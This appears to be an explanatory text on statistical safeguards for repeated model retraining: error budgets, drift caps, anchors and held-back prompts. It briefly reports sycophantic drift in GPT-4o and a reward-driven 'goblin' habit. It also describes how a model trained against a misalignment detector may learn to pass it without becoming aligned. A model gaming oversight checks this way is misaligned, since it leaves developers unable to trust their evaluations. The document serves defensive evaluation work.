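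Each test in the table still has a 2.5% chance of accepting a checkpoint exactly at the cap. Over ten such tests, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance can reach 22%. To keep the total below 5%, the team can lower each test's chance to 0.5%. Checking the 5-point cap at round ten then takes about 1,100 prompts instead of 740.

This works if the team knows how many tests it will run. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025; revised September 2026) sets out a method for an unlimited number of tests. The name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is useful. Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test that has a small, controlled chance of error.

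Their method compares a candidate with the current model on one fixed measure and accepts it only if there is enough evidence that it is better. Each attempt has four steps:

1. The team chooses a candidate, using any development data it likes, then freezes the candidate, the current model and the test.
2. It reserves part of the error budget before seeing any test results.
3. It collects fresh paired results from the two models.
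4. It installs the candidate if the test passes and otherwise keeps the current model. The reserved error allowance is gone in either case.

If the total error budget is $\delta$, attempt $k$ can receive

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)} = \frac{\delta}{k} - \frac{\delta}{k+1}$$

The sum of these allowances never exceeds $\delta$, because each subtracted term cancels the next added one. If $\delta$ is 5%, the first attempt gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%.

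The number $k$ counts every attempt, including failures. If only acceptances counted, a team could keep testing useless candidates at the same significance level until one passed by luck. With twenty independent attempts at a 5% error rate, the chance that at least one useless candidate passes is 64%.

### Why the total stays below the budget

Let $H_k$ be the event that candidate $k$ is no better than the current model, and $A_k$ the event that the team accepts it. $G_k$ is everything that has happened before the test, including the choice of candidate. A valid test satisfies

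$$\Pr(A_k \mid G_k) \le \alpha_k \quad \text{whenever } H_k \text{ is true}$$

The theorem states that the probability of ever accepting a candidate that is no better is at most $\delta$:

$$\Pr(\text{at least one false acceptance}) \le \delta$$

The proof is short. Once the team has frozen the candidate and the current model, $H_k$ is either true or false, even though nobody knows which. Write $\mathbf{1}_{H_k}$ for a number that is 1 if $H_k$ is true and 0 otherwise. The probability of a false acceptance at attempt $k$ is then

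$$\Pr(H_k \text{ and } A_k) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}_{H_k}\Pr(A_k \mid G_k)\big] \le \mathbb{E}[\alpha_k]$$

The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The allowances add up to at most $\delta$, so the probability of at least one error across the rounds is also at most $\delta$.

The attempts don't have to be independent, so each candidate can depend on earlier results, as it always does in iterative training. But the team must choose each candidate before seeing its results on the current test, and the training loop must not be able to change the test or erase failed attempts.

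Wu and colleagues also show that a team can reuse a fixed pool of test items if it draws a new random sample for every attempt. The guarantee then covers performance on that pool. Repeated feedback may still produce models that improve on those items but not elsewhere, so a team testing values would also need prompts that it has never used to make decisions.

### What strict improvement protects

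The method compares each candidate only with the current model, but it still prevents bio-creep on its chosen measure because a series of true improvements can't end below $M_0$. With a 5% error budget, the score has at least a 95% chance of never falling across the whole series.

This depends on requiring an improvement. Wu and colleagues point out that a rule allowing small losses can use the same error budget and still let those losses accumulate.

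The guarantee applies only to what is measured. Suppose ten accepted rounds each raise a model's coding score by 2 points and its rate of flattery by 2 points. If only coding is measured, the method works as intended, yet flattery rises by 20 points. Combining the two into one score doesn't solve this, because a large gain in coding could still outweigh a rise in flattery.

Few rounds can improve every value, so a team can require improvement on the measure a round is meant to raise and cap drift on each of the others.

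### Tests of the method

Wu and colleagues first tested the method on a small mathematical problem. A program estimated the areas under 36 curves, and its score was the share of estimates within a chosen margin of the correct answer. Each proposal changed how many intervals the program divided a curve into. The researchers ran 2,000 series of 40 rounds for each of two margins.

The comparison covered four rules. The first, screening alone, accepted a proposal if it did better on eight paired results. The second and third added a confirmation test, one with a 5% error rate every time and the other with the shrinking allowances above. The fourth rejected every proposal. A false acceptance here means accepting a change that brought no improvement.

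| Margin | Rule | Series with a false acceptance | Final score | Paired results used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Screening alone | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| 0.001 | 5% test every time | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| 0.001 | Shrinking allowances | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| 0.001 | Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |
| 0.0001 | Screening alone | 0% | 61.0% | 320 |
| 0.0001 | 5% test every time | 0% | 61.0% | 859 |
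| 0.0001 | Shrinking allowances | 0% | 61.0% | 1,021 |
| 0.0001 | Reject everything | 0% | 33.3% | 0 |

With screening alone, 76.5% of the series included a harmful change, but the average final score was only about 2 points lower than with confirmation tests. At the stricter margin, screening alone made no errors. The ordinary 5% test did as well as the error budget in both settings and used less data, so this experiment supports confirmation tests but gives no reason to prefer shrinking allowances.

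In a second simulation, with artificial gains and losses, the error budget did reduce the share of series with a false acceptance, from 3.4–4.0% to at most 0.2%. Nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes with no effect, and it also rejected useful changes. In one setting with small gains, it accepted an average of 0.32 real improvements per series, compared with 1.30 under the ordinary 5% test.

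The researchers also tried the method on a real image classifier with 100 categories, trained on ImageNet-100. In each of two rounds, they trained the current model further at three learning rates, picked the version that did best on development images, and compared it with the current model on 25,000 randomly drawn test images.

In the first round, the candidate scored 11.9 points higher, and the researchers accepted it. Part of that gain came from more training. On images held back until the end, the original model scored 65.4%, a version with the same extra training at the old learning rate scored 68.8%, and the accepted model scored 77.4%.

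In the second round, the candidate was 0.4 points better on the development images but slightly worse on the test images, so the researchers kept the current model. An ordinary 5% test would have led to the same decision. The experiment shows that the procedure can run on a real training loop, but two attempts are far too few to measure its error rate.

### How the error allowance runs out

After two attempts, the classifier experiment had used two-thirds of its 5% error budget. Later attempts had to share what was left, and smaller allowances require stronger evidence. For a true improvement of $\mu$ and a chance $\beta$ of missing it, Wu and colleagues show that the following number of paired observations is enough:

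$$n > \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha_k)} + \sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\right)^2$$

The next table applies this to a 5-point improvement, with a 5% error budget and an 80% chance of detection. The last column gives the approximate requirement for a test that counts changed marks, assuming 10% of marks change.

| Attempt | Error allowance | Enough by the general formula | Counting changed marks |
|---|---|---|---|
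| 1 | 2.5% | 8,100 | 310 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 13,100 | 690 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 18,200 | 1,100 |

The general formula requires a large sample because it assumes almost nothing about the scores and must cover the case where every mark changes. A team comparing neighbouring checkpoints with yes-or-no marks can usually use a much smaller sample. But for a 1-point improvement, the numbers in both columns are 25 times larger.

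The amount of evaluation data needed grows slowly with each attempt, so an error budget can cover many attempts if the evaluation grows to match. If the evaluation stays the same size, later attempts are less likely to detect a real improvement. In Wu and colleagues' simulation with small gains and at most 512 observations, the confirmation test detected a real improvement 24% of the time at the first attempt, 4.6% at the tenth and 1% at the fortieth. Even the best possible test could have reached only 4% at the fortieth.

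Wu and colleagues prove that, in simulations like this one, only finitely many candidates would be accepted even if the attempts continued forever. The proof gives no useful estimate of when acceptances would stop. In practice, a team would notice long before then that good candidates had almost no chance of passing.

### Windows and earned allowance

A team can restore its error allowance by weakening the guarantee to limit the chance of a wrong acceptance only within a moving window of, say, any ten consecutive rounds. Each round can then have a 0.5% chance of a wrong acceptance, indefinitely. Over 100 rounds, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance could reach 39%, and a bad checkpoint accepted in round five remains part of the model's history after that round leaves the window.

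Another option is to increase the error allowance after each accepted update. These methods usually limit the expected proportion of acceptances that are wrong. If that proportion is 5%, a team that accepts 20 updates may expect one of them to be bad. A long run of easy improvements can also build up enough allowance to let a doubtful update through. These methods may be reasonable for small changes in writing style, but they are poorly suited to a value where one bad acceptance could cause serious harm.

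Feng and colleagues used related ideas in the medical-software rules described earlier. BAC limits the number of bad approvals, while BABR limits their proportion.

Some developers may not want a limit on total error. ZayxShawn (*PACE*, 2026) tested a betting method that limits the chance of error separately for each proposed change to an AI agent's instructions. In experiments with models of up to 3 billion parameters and no real improvement available, accepting every change that scored higher led to 13 to 21 changes per run, while the betting method accepted almost none. ZayxShawn argues that a correction across rounds is unnecessary, partly because one such correction sometimes caused the agent to miss a real improvement.

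That argument is strongest when there are few candidates and mistakes are easy to reverse. With a 5% error limit for each candidate, a team that tests 100 useless candidates could wrongly accept five of them on average. A team that tries many variants in every round therefore needs an overall limit more than a team that tests a single checkpoint does.

### When users and prompts change

An error budget controls mistakes only on the population the test represents, so its guarantee no longer holds if users start asking different questions. Even an unchanged model can perform worse after such a change.

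In *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, Feng (2020) designed a method for approving updates to medical software when conditions change over time. It runs several approval rules at once, from very cautious to very permissive, and gives more weight to those that have recently led to fewer prediction errors. It can also decline to make a prediction, for a fixed penalty, and leave the decision to a doctor.

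In four simulations, the version that searched over 12 rules matched or outperformed the best of four fixed rules. Repeated statistical tests worked well when the population was stable, but poorly when it changed just after each approval. The adaptive method responded to those changes by abstaining from predictions more often.

Unlike an error budget, the guarantee limits the average prediction loss over time to the loss assigned to declining plus a margin, so it can allow a bad approval if the software performs well enough in other periods. It assumes that the population changes by no more than a known amount at each step and that correct labels are available for the new data. Feng covers only one performance measure and leaves controlling several at once to later work.

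These conditions are hard to meet when testing values. A team rarely knows how far its users' questions will change, and it may have no agreed correct answers. A language model could hand some requests to a person, but handing over every doubtful conversation would be expensive.

### SEA and Safe Harness

Two projects from 2026 apply these ideas to AI agents that change their own instructions, code or tools. Both keep the underlying language model fixed, so their results don't directly cover retraining.

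*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes SEA, which uses an error budget based on earlier work by Wu and colleagues. SEA is also meant to account for the way an accepted change can alter the tasks an agent later faces. Before accepting a change, its test reduces the estimated improvement by a penalty based on how much the distribution of scores has shifted.

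However, SEA accepts a change if the lower confidence bound is no more than a small tolerance below zero. It can therefore accept slight losses, so Wu and colleagues' guarantee that the score never falls does not apply to it. Sengupta also does not prove that the error budget remains valid when the agent generates its own proposals and changes its own environment. The size of the penalty depends on a setting that the developer has to choose, because the system has no validated way to estimate that setting while running.

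There is little live evidence for SEA's acceptance test. In its only live trial, on 52 programming problems, the test accepted no changes. That run solved 36 problems and a control with the same effective configuration solved 29, so the difference was noise. Sengupta left the test out of the full system because a round took about 90 minutes, compared with 7 minutes for the other components combined.

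*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses damage to what already works more directly. Its main rule requires a large enough improvement on tasks where the agent currently fails and limits the average change, in either direction, on tasks where it succeeds. The improvement must also outweigh the largest permitted loss on the successful tasks, after allowing for measurement error.

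If the error probabilities for all rounds add up to no more than the error budget, the total improvement in average performance is very likely to be at least the sum of the minimum gains established at each acceptance.

They also prove a limit on how far performance on individual tasks can move from the original agent's, averaged over tasks. This is close to a drift budget, but it quickly becomes too loose to be useful. Suppose an agent scores 80% and fails 20% of the time throughout. Each accepted change must add at least 5 points through better results on failed tasks, and may change results on successful tasks by an average of 5 points. Even with no measurement error, the limit is 43 points after one accepted change and more than 100 after four. A team that wants a 5-point cap still has to measure the distance from the original agent directly.

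The rule can also reject many good changes. In an experiment with coding problems, 26% to 39% of the proposals from three methods appeared to meet the researchers' target on separate tasks, but only 2 of 288 passed the original validation. Further runs confirmed that one rejected proposal was a real improvement.

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their main guarantees are about averages. An average change of 5 points could mean a small change on every task, or complete failure on one task in twenty that the agent used to do well. To protect particular groups of tasks, the developer needs a separate estimate for each group. If an update changes what users ask for, the developer also needs a limit on the effect of that change before releasing the update.

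## Running the three comparisons together over ten rounds

This invented example applies the different rules to the same data. A developer retrains a model ten times and measures the share of unwanted answers, such as flattering ones, after each round. The specification allows a share of at most 15%, and the drift budget allows a rise of at most 5 percentage points from $M_0$. The measured difference between any two checkpoints has a standard error of 2 points.

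| Round | Unwanted answers | Step | Displacement | Upper limit on displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | – | – | – |
| 1 | 10.9% | +0.9 | +0.9 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 11.7% | +0.8 | +1.7 | 4.99 |
| 3 | 12.9% | +1.2 | +2.9 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 13.6% | +0.7 | +3.6 | 6.9 |
| 5 | 14.8% | +1.2 | +4.8 | 8.1 |
| 6 | 15.7% | +0.9 | +5.7 | 9.0 |
| 7 | 16.5% | +0.8 | +6.5 | 9.8 |
| 8 | 17.6% | +1.1 | +7.6 | 10.9 |
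| 9 | 18.2% | +0.6 | +8.2 | 11.5 |
| 10 | 19.4% | +1.2 | +9.4 | 12.7 |

The last column is a one-sided 95% upper limit, calculated as the measured displacement plus 1.645 standard errors, or 3.3 points. In a single planned test, the true displacement exceeds this limit 5% of the time.

| Rule | Reports a problem when | First alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Step test | a step reaches 3.9 points | never |
| Developer must show that displacement is within budget | the upper limit exceeds 5 points | round 3 |
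| Anchor test, uncorrected | displacement reaches 3.9 points | round 5 |
| Anchor test, corrected for ten looks | displacement reaches 5.6 points | round 6 |
| Specification limit | the measured rate exceeds 15% | round 6 |
| Evaluator must show that displacement is over budget | displacement reaches 8.3 points | round 10 |

The step test never comes close to raising an alarm, although the rate of unwanted answers nearly doubles. A CUSUM with the earlier example's allowance of 0.5 points and limit of 5 would not raise one either, because it would reach only 4.4 by round ten.

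Shifting the burden of proof moves the budget alarm from round 3 to round 10. An alarm at round 3 is a reason to collect more data but not strong evidence of drift, because an unchanged model would fail the same check about one time in five. The European Commission's Code takes a similar approach to uncertainty by requiring companies to leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error when they compare a model with a safe reference model.

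The anchor test at round 5 shows only that the rate has changed, because a displacement of 4.8 points is still inside the budget. The specification alarm at round 6 is uncertain because one score has a standard error of 1.4 points, so the true rate could be below 15% even though the measured rate is 15.7%. If the developer had to show that the rate was below the limit, that check would fail at round 3 too.

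With this much noise in real scores, some measured steps would be downward, and any of the alarms could come a few rounds earlier or later. As in the earlier example of ten 1-point steps, at least one step test would fire about half the time, but it would only flag a round that looked bad by chance.

### What to settle before round 1

The team should freeze five things before it trains anything:

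1. $M_0$, along with its settings, the prompts and the grader.
2. The version of the specification and the 15% limit.
3. A reserved set of prompts, which nobody uses in ordinary rounds.
4. The drift budget, the error budget and the thresholds that follow from them.
5. The response to each alarm, including whether training stops and which checkpoint users get in the meantime.

Working out the thresholds early can reveal that the evaluation is too small. Suppose the team splits a 5% error budget equally over the ten rounds. The upper limit then adds 5.2 points to the measured displacement, so even a model with no measured change would fail a 5-point displacement budget. With about 1,200 prompts instead of 640, an unchanged model would pass 80% of the time.

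Sahoo and colleagues fixed their stopping rules in advance. A run ended at the first of several events, such as drift above the threshold, a cycle that satisfied none of its constraints, or three cycles in a row with almost no change in quality. Constraint violations took priority over the other rules. A training team can rank its alarms the same way so it doesn't have to argue about a dangerous answer while a quality score is still rising.

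Whoever set the caps should also control any change to a threshold, and changes should apply only to future rounds. The European Commission's Code offers a useful model for keeping this control separate from training. It accepts as sufficient an arrangement in which the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or product development, though smaller companies need only assign the monitoring to an executive. The Code also requires companies to log each update to their safety framework with a version number, a date and an account of how and why the document changed, and threshold changes should be logged the same way.

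### What to run every round and what to run at intervals

After every round, the team runs $M_k$ and $M_0$ on the regular prompts and has the same grader mark both. These results give the displacement and the specification score. The team computes the step using the stored score of $M_{k-1}$, without rerunning that model unless the repeated score of $M_0$ shows that the evaluation has changed. Someone also reads the answers whose marks changed, and the team logs the attempt whether or not it keeps the checkpoint.

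Slower checks can run at a fixed interval, such as every five rounds, and also at each release and after each alarm. They include the reserved prompts, human grading of a sample of answers, and tests of traits that the specification doesn't mention.

The Code divides the work similarly. Companies run lighter tests at trigger points they choose in advance, such as a date, a stage of development or an amount of computing power. They run a full assessment before a model goes on the market, and the Code suggests that evaluators need at least 20 business days for most of the risks it covers. A team can't spend that long after every round, but it can before a release or a change of anchor.

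Outside evaluators could do part of this slower work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that evaluators working inside a developer examine training runs and intermediate checkpoints as well as the final model. They could also check whether the training environments reward harmful behaviour. This check would be particularly helpful for slow drift, because a cause that acts in every round may be easier to find in the reward than in the scores.

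### Tracing an alarm

If the corrected anchor test indicates drift at round 6, the team should first run $M_0$ and $M_6$ on new prompts to confirm the change, then find out which topics, languages or system prompts account for most of it.

If one round caused a sudden rise, the team can find it by testing the middle stored checkpoint, checking which half contains the rise, and repeating the process on that half. With ten rounds, this takes at most four tests.

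In the example, the middle checkpoint is $M_3$. The rate rose 2.9 points from $M_0$ to $M_3$ and 2.8 points from $M_3$ to $M_6$, which suggests a steady drift. Both increases are below the original evaluation's detection threshold, so the team can't be sure of this. With 2,560 prompts, the standard error falls to 1 point and both increases become detectable. The larger evaluation is practical because the team has to run it only once on each of the three checkpoints.

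OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that grew over several model versions without one obvious cause. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, but the rise did not look especially alarming at the time. A bigger increase with GPT-5.4 led to a second investigation.

OpenAI found its first lead by splitting the data by setting. A "Nerdy" personality that users could select produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The investigators then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without mentions of goblins or gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style was higher for answers that mentioned the creatures.

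The habit also spread to answers written without the Nerdy prompt, where mentions rose by nearly the same proportion during training. OpenAI found many more mentions in GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data, and it describes a loop in which a model's rewarded answers become training examples that strengthen the habit.

Checking the reward directly works well for slow drift, because detecting one round's effect on the model can take 20,000 prompts. A judge whose preferences correlate with flattery at only 0.02 can raise flattery by a point per round, as calculated earlier. Detecting that correlation also takes about 20,000 scored answers, but six rounds of training may already have produced them, so the team would only need to label them for flattery.

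Drift may also have no single cause. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that several changes each looked beneficial when tested separately but may have caused the problem together. One was a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. In such a case, removing one change at a time may not reveal much, so the team also has to test combinations.

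### When no single round is to blame

Returning to an earlier checkpoint is the quickest remedy. OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

In the invented example, $M_5$ is the latest checkpoint whose measured scores meet both limits, but it has only 0.2 points of its drift budget left. $M_2$ is the last checkpoint that passed the stricter check, and it has 3.3 points left. If the developer returns to $M_2$ without removing the cause of the drift, and the rate keeps rising at its average pace, the displacement will exceed 5 points again in the fourth new round. Returning to $M_2$ also loses whatever the later rounds improved.

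**Restarting from the anchor with revised data** takes longer but can remove the cause. Roe and colleagues' experiments support restarting, since traits seldom built up when every cycle began from the initial model. The team has to filter or replace any training data that $M_1$ to $M_6$ wrote, because the habit can return through it. The team should also check models that are already in training. GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause of the goblin habit, and the habit was stronger in it than in GPT-5.4, even though GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality.

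**Accepting the change openly** is reasonable if people decide that the new behaviour is better or that the improvement elsewhere is worth the loss. At round 5 this would mean allowing more drift while keeping the specification. From round 6 it would mean relaxing the specification too. The record should name who decided and why, and the team should keep reporting results under the old limits as well as the new ones. If a deliberate change is large enough to require an updated report, the European Commission's Code also requires the company to finish a new full assessment before it releases the changed model.

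A new system prompt can reduce the harm while the team decides. OpenAI used one before rolling back GPT-4o, and another to suppress GPT-5.5's mentions of goblins in Codex, its coding tool. The prompt changes what users see but not the model's weights, so if the next round starts from those weights, it inherits the drift. The team should therefore test each checkpoint with and without the added prompt.

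### Replacing the anchor

After many rounds, a team may have good reasons to replace $M_0$ as the anchor, for example because the model now does work that $M_0$ can't do. Re-anchoring should meet three conditions:

- The new anchor has passed a full review against the specification, including the reserved prompts.
- The old anchor stays in the record, and the team can still run it.
- The displacement so far counts towards the permanent cap.

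If $M_a$ is the new anchor, the total displacement is

$$s(M_k) - s(M_0) = \big[s(M_k) - s(M_a)\big] + \big[s(M_a) - s(M_0)\big]$$

Suppose the team re-anchors at $M_4$, when displacement is 3.6 points and only 1.4 points of the original budget remain. At round 6 the rate is 2.1 points above $M_4$, which looks harmless, but the total displacement is 5.7 points, 0.7 over the original budget.

If the team drops the second bracket and restarts from zero, the anchor test gradually loses its purpose. The next table shows this for the example.

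| Anchor replaced | Largest measured displacement from the current anchor | Uncorrected anchor test fires |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 9.4 | round 5 |
| Every three rounds | 2.9 | never |
| Every two rounds | 2.1 | never |
| Every round | 1.2 | never |

If the anchor is replaced every round, displacement is just the latest step, so the anchor test compares each checkpoint with the previous one. Even the strict check that failed at round 3 would pass every round, because no step exceeds 1.7 points.

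The baseline can change without anyone deciding to change it. A script that always compares new checkpoints with "the current production model" uses a new baseline after every release. The report still has a column called "change from baseline", and readers have no reason to suspect that the baseline moved. Feng and colleagues note that manufacturers of medical products have at times benefited from frequent changes, because competitors find it hard to compare their own products with a moving benchmark.

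Their BABR rule suggests a further condition, which is that a version can become the new benchmark only if it was already approved and tests show it to be better than the previous benchmark. This keeps small losses from adding up across anchors, as strict improvement does in Wu and colleagues' method. The rule also grants extra error allowance for new benchmarks but not for approvals, since a developer could collect endless approvals by alternating between two versions that are each acceptable relative to the other. When there is no agreement on which direction is better for a value, a team can't require improvement and has to rely on the review and the permanent cap.

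An anchor can also turn out to be flawed after the team has relied on it. Under the European Commission's Code, if a safe reference model loses that status, the company has six months to find another suitable reference for the models that depended on it or to carry out the assessments it had skipped. A team that records which anchor it used to accept each checkpoint will know which checkpoints to review.

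### Retraining until a check passes

If a team responds to a failed checkpoint by changing the data slightly and retraining until one passes, that pass is weaker evidence than a pass without retries. How much weaker depends on how the attempts are related.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, an Alignment Forum post, gives an example in which 10% of training ideas produce an aligned model. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If developers discard every model that fails and try a new random idea, half of the models that pass will be aligned, however many attempts it takes. If they instead train a model to pass the test, the share would probably fall back to about 10%, according to the post, because the model can learn to pass without becoming aligned. This estimate is a judgement about how training behaves, not a mathematical result.

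The favourable case requires independent attempts. One commenter on the post objects that alignment ideas may often succeed or fail together, and this is even more likely for small variations on the same data. Suppose a dataset is equally likely to be sound or faulty. Models trained on sound data pass the check 80% of the time, models trained on faulty data pass 5% of the time, and the team uses new prompts for each attempt. If the first attempt passes, there is a 94% chance that the data are sound. If the first three attempts fail and the fourth passes, the chance is 13%.

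A reader who learns only that the model passed within four attempts would estimate the chance at 84%, so the result should include the number of attempts.

Test results can also shape training without anyone training on the test itself. In *SURE* (2026), a repeated safety-training process, developers evaluate each cycle's model on a separate test set and use the results to decide what data the next cycle needs. This repairs weaknesses efficiently, but if the next checkpoint improves on that test set, part of the improvement may be specific to its questions. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the Alignment Forum post, argues that what developers leave out of training determines how well they can still measure alignment.

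Reserved prompts let the team measure drift on prompts that have not influenced training. Suppose a retrained $M_6$ gives unwanted answers to 11% of the regular prompts and 17% of the reserved ones, while $M_0$ gave them to 10% of each. The 6-point gap is just over two standard errors, after combining the sampling error of all four scores, so the retraining probably corrected answers to the regular prompts more than it corrected the behaviour in general. Once the team uses this result to choose new data, the reserved prompts have influenced training, and the team needs new ones for later checks.

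New prompts for every attempt would avoid the problem, but they are expensive. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives a formula for the total number of test examples needed over $T$ attempts:

$$n \ge \frac{T\ln(2T/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable error in a score and $\delta$ is the chance that any score's error exceeds it. For ten attempts, with $\varepsilon$ at 5 points and $\delta$ at 5%, the total is about 12,000, or 1,200 per attempt. The formula assumes very little about the scores. For rates near 15%, the usual normal approximation gives about 400 per attempt.

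Researchers have also found ways to reuse a test set safely. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) presents a method for checking many hypotheses on the same held-back data, even when each hypothesis depends on earlier results. However, *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) reports that existing methods for guaranteeing safe reuse need very large datasets. It presents procedures for smaller datasets, under which the developer learns only whether each modification passed.

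Telling the developer only whether each attempt passed or failed limits how far they can adapt to the test. Before the tenth attempt there are only $2^9$ possible histories of passes and failures. If the developer's choices depend on the test only through that history, ten attempts can involve at most $2^{10} - 1 = 1{,}023$ different tests. Dividing a 5% error allowance equally among them gives each about 0.005%. This protects against any way of using the feedback but makes good modifications hard to approve. Feng and colleagues improved on this by passing the error allowance of an approved modification on to later tests and by accounting for the similarity between successive models. In their experiments, these procedures controlled the error rate and approved substantially more good modifications.

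A team looking for the cause of an alarm needs to read individual answers as well as pass-or-fail results. It can use the regular prompts for this, while a separate group runs the reserved prompts and tells the training team only whether the checkpoint passed.
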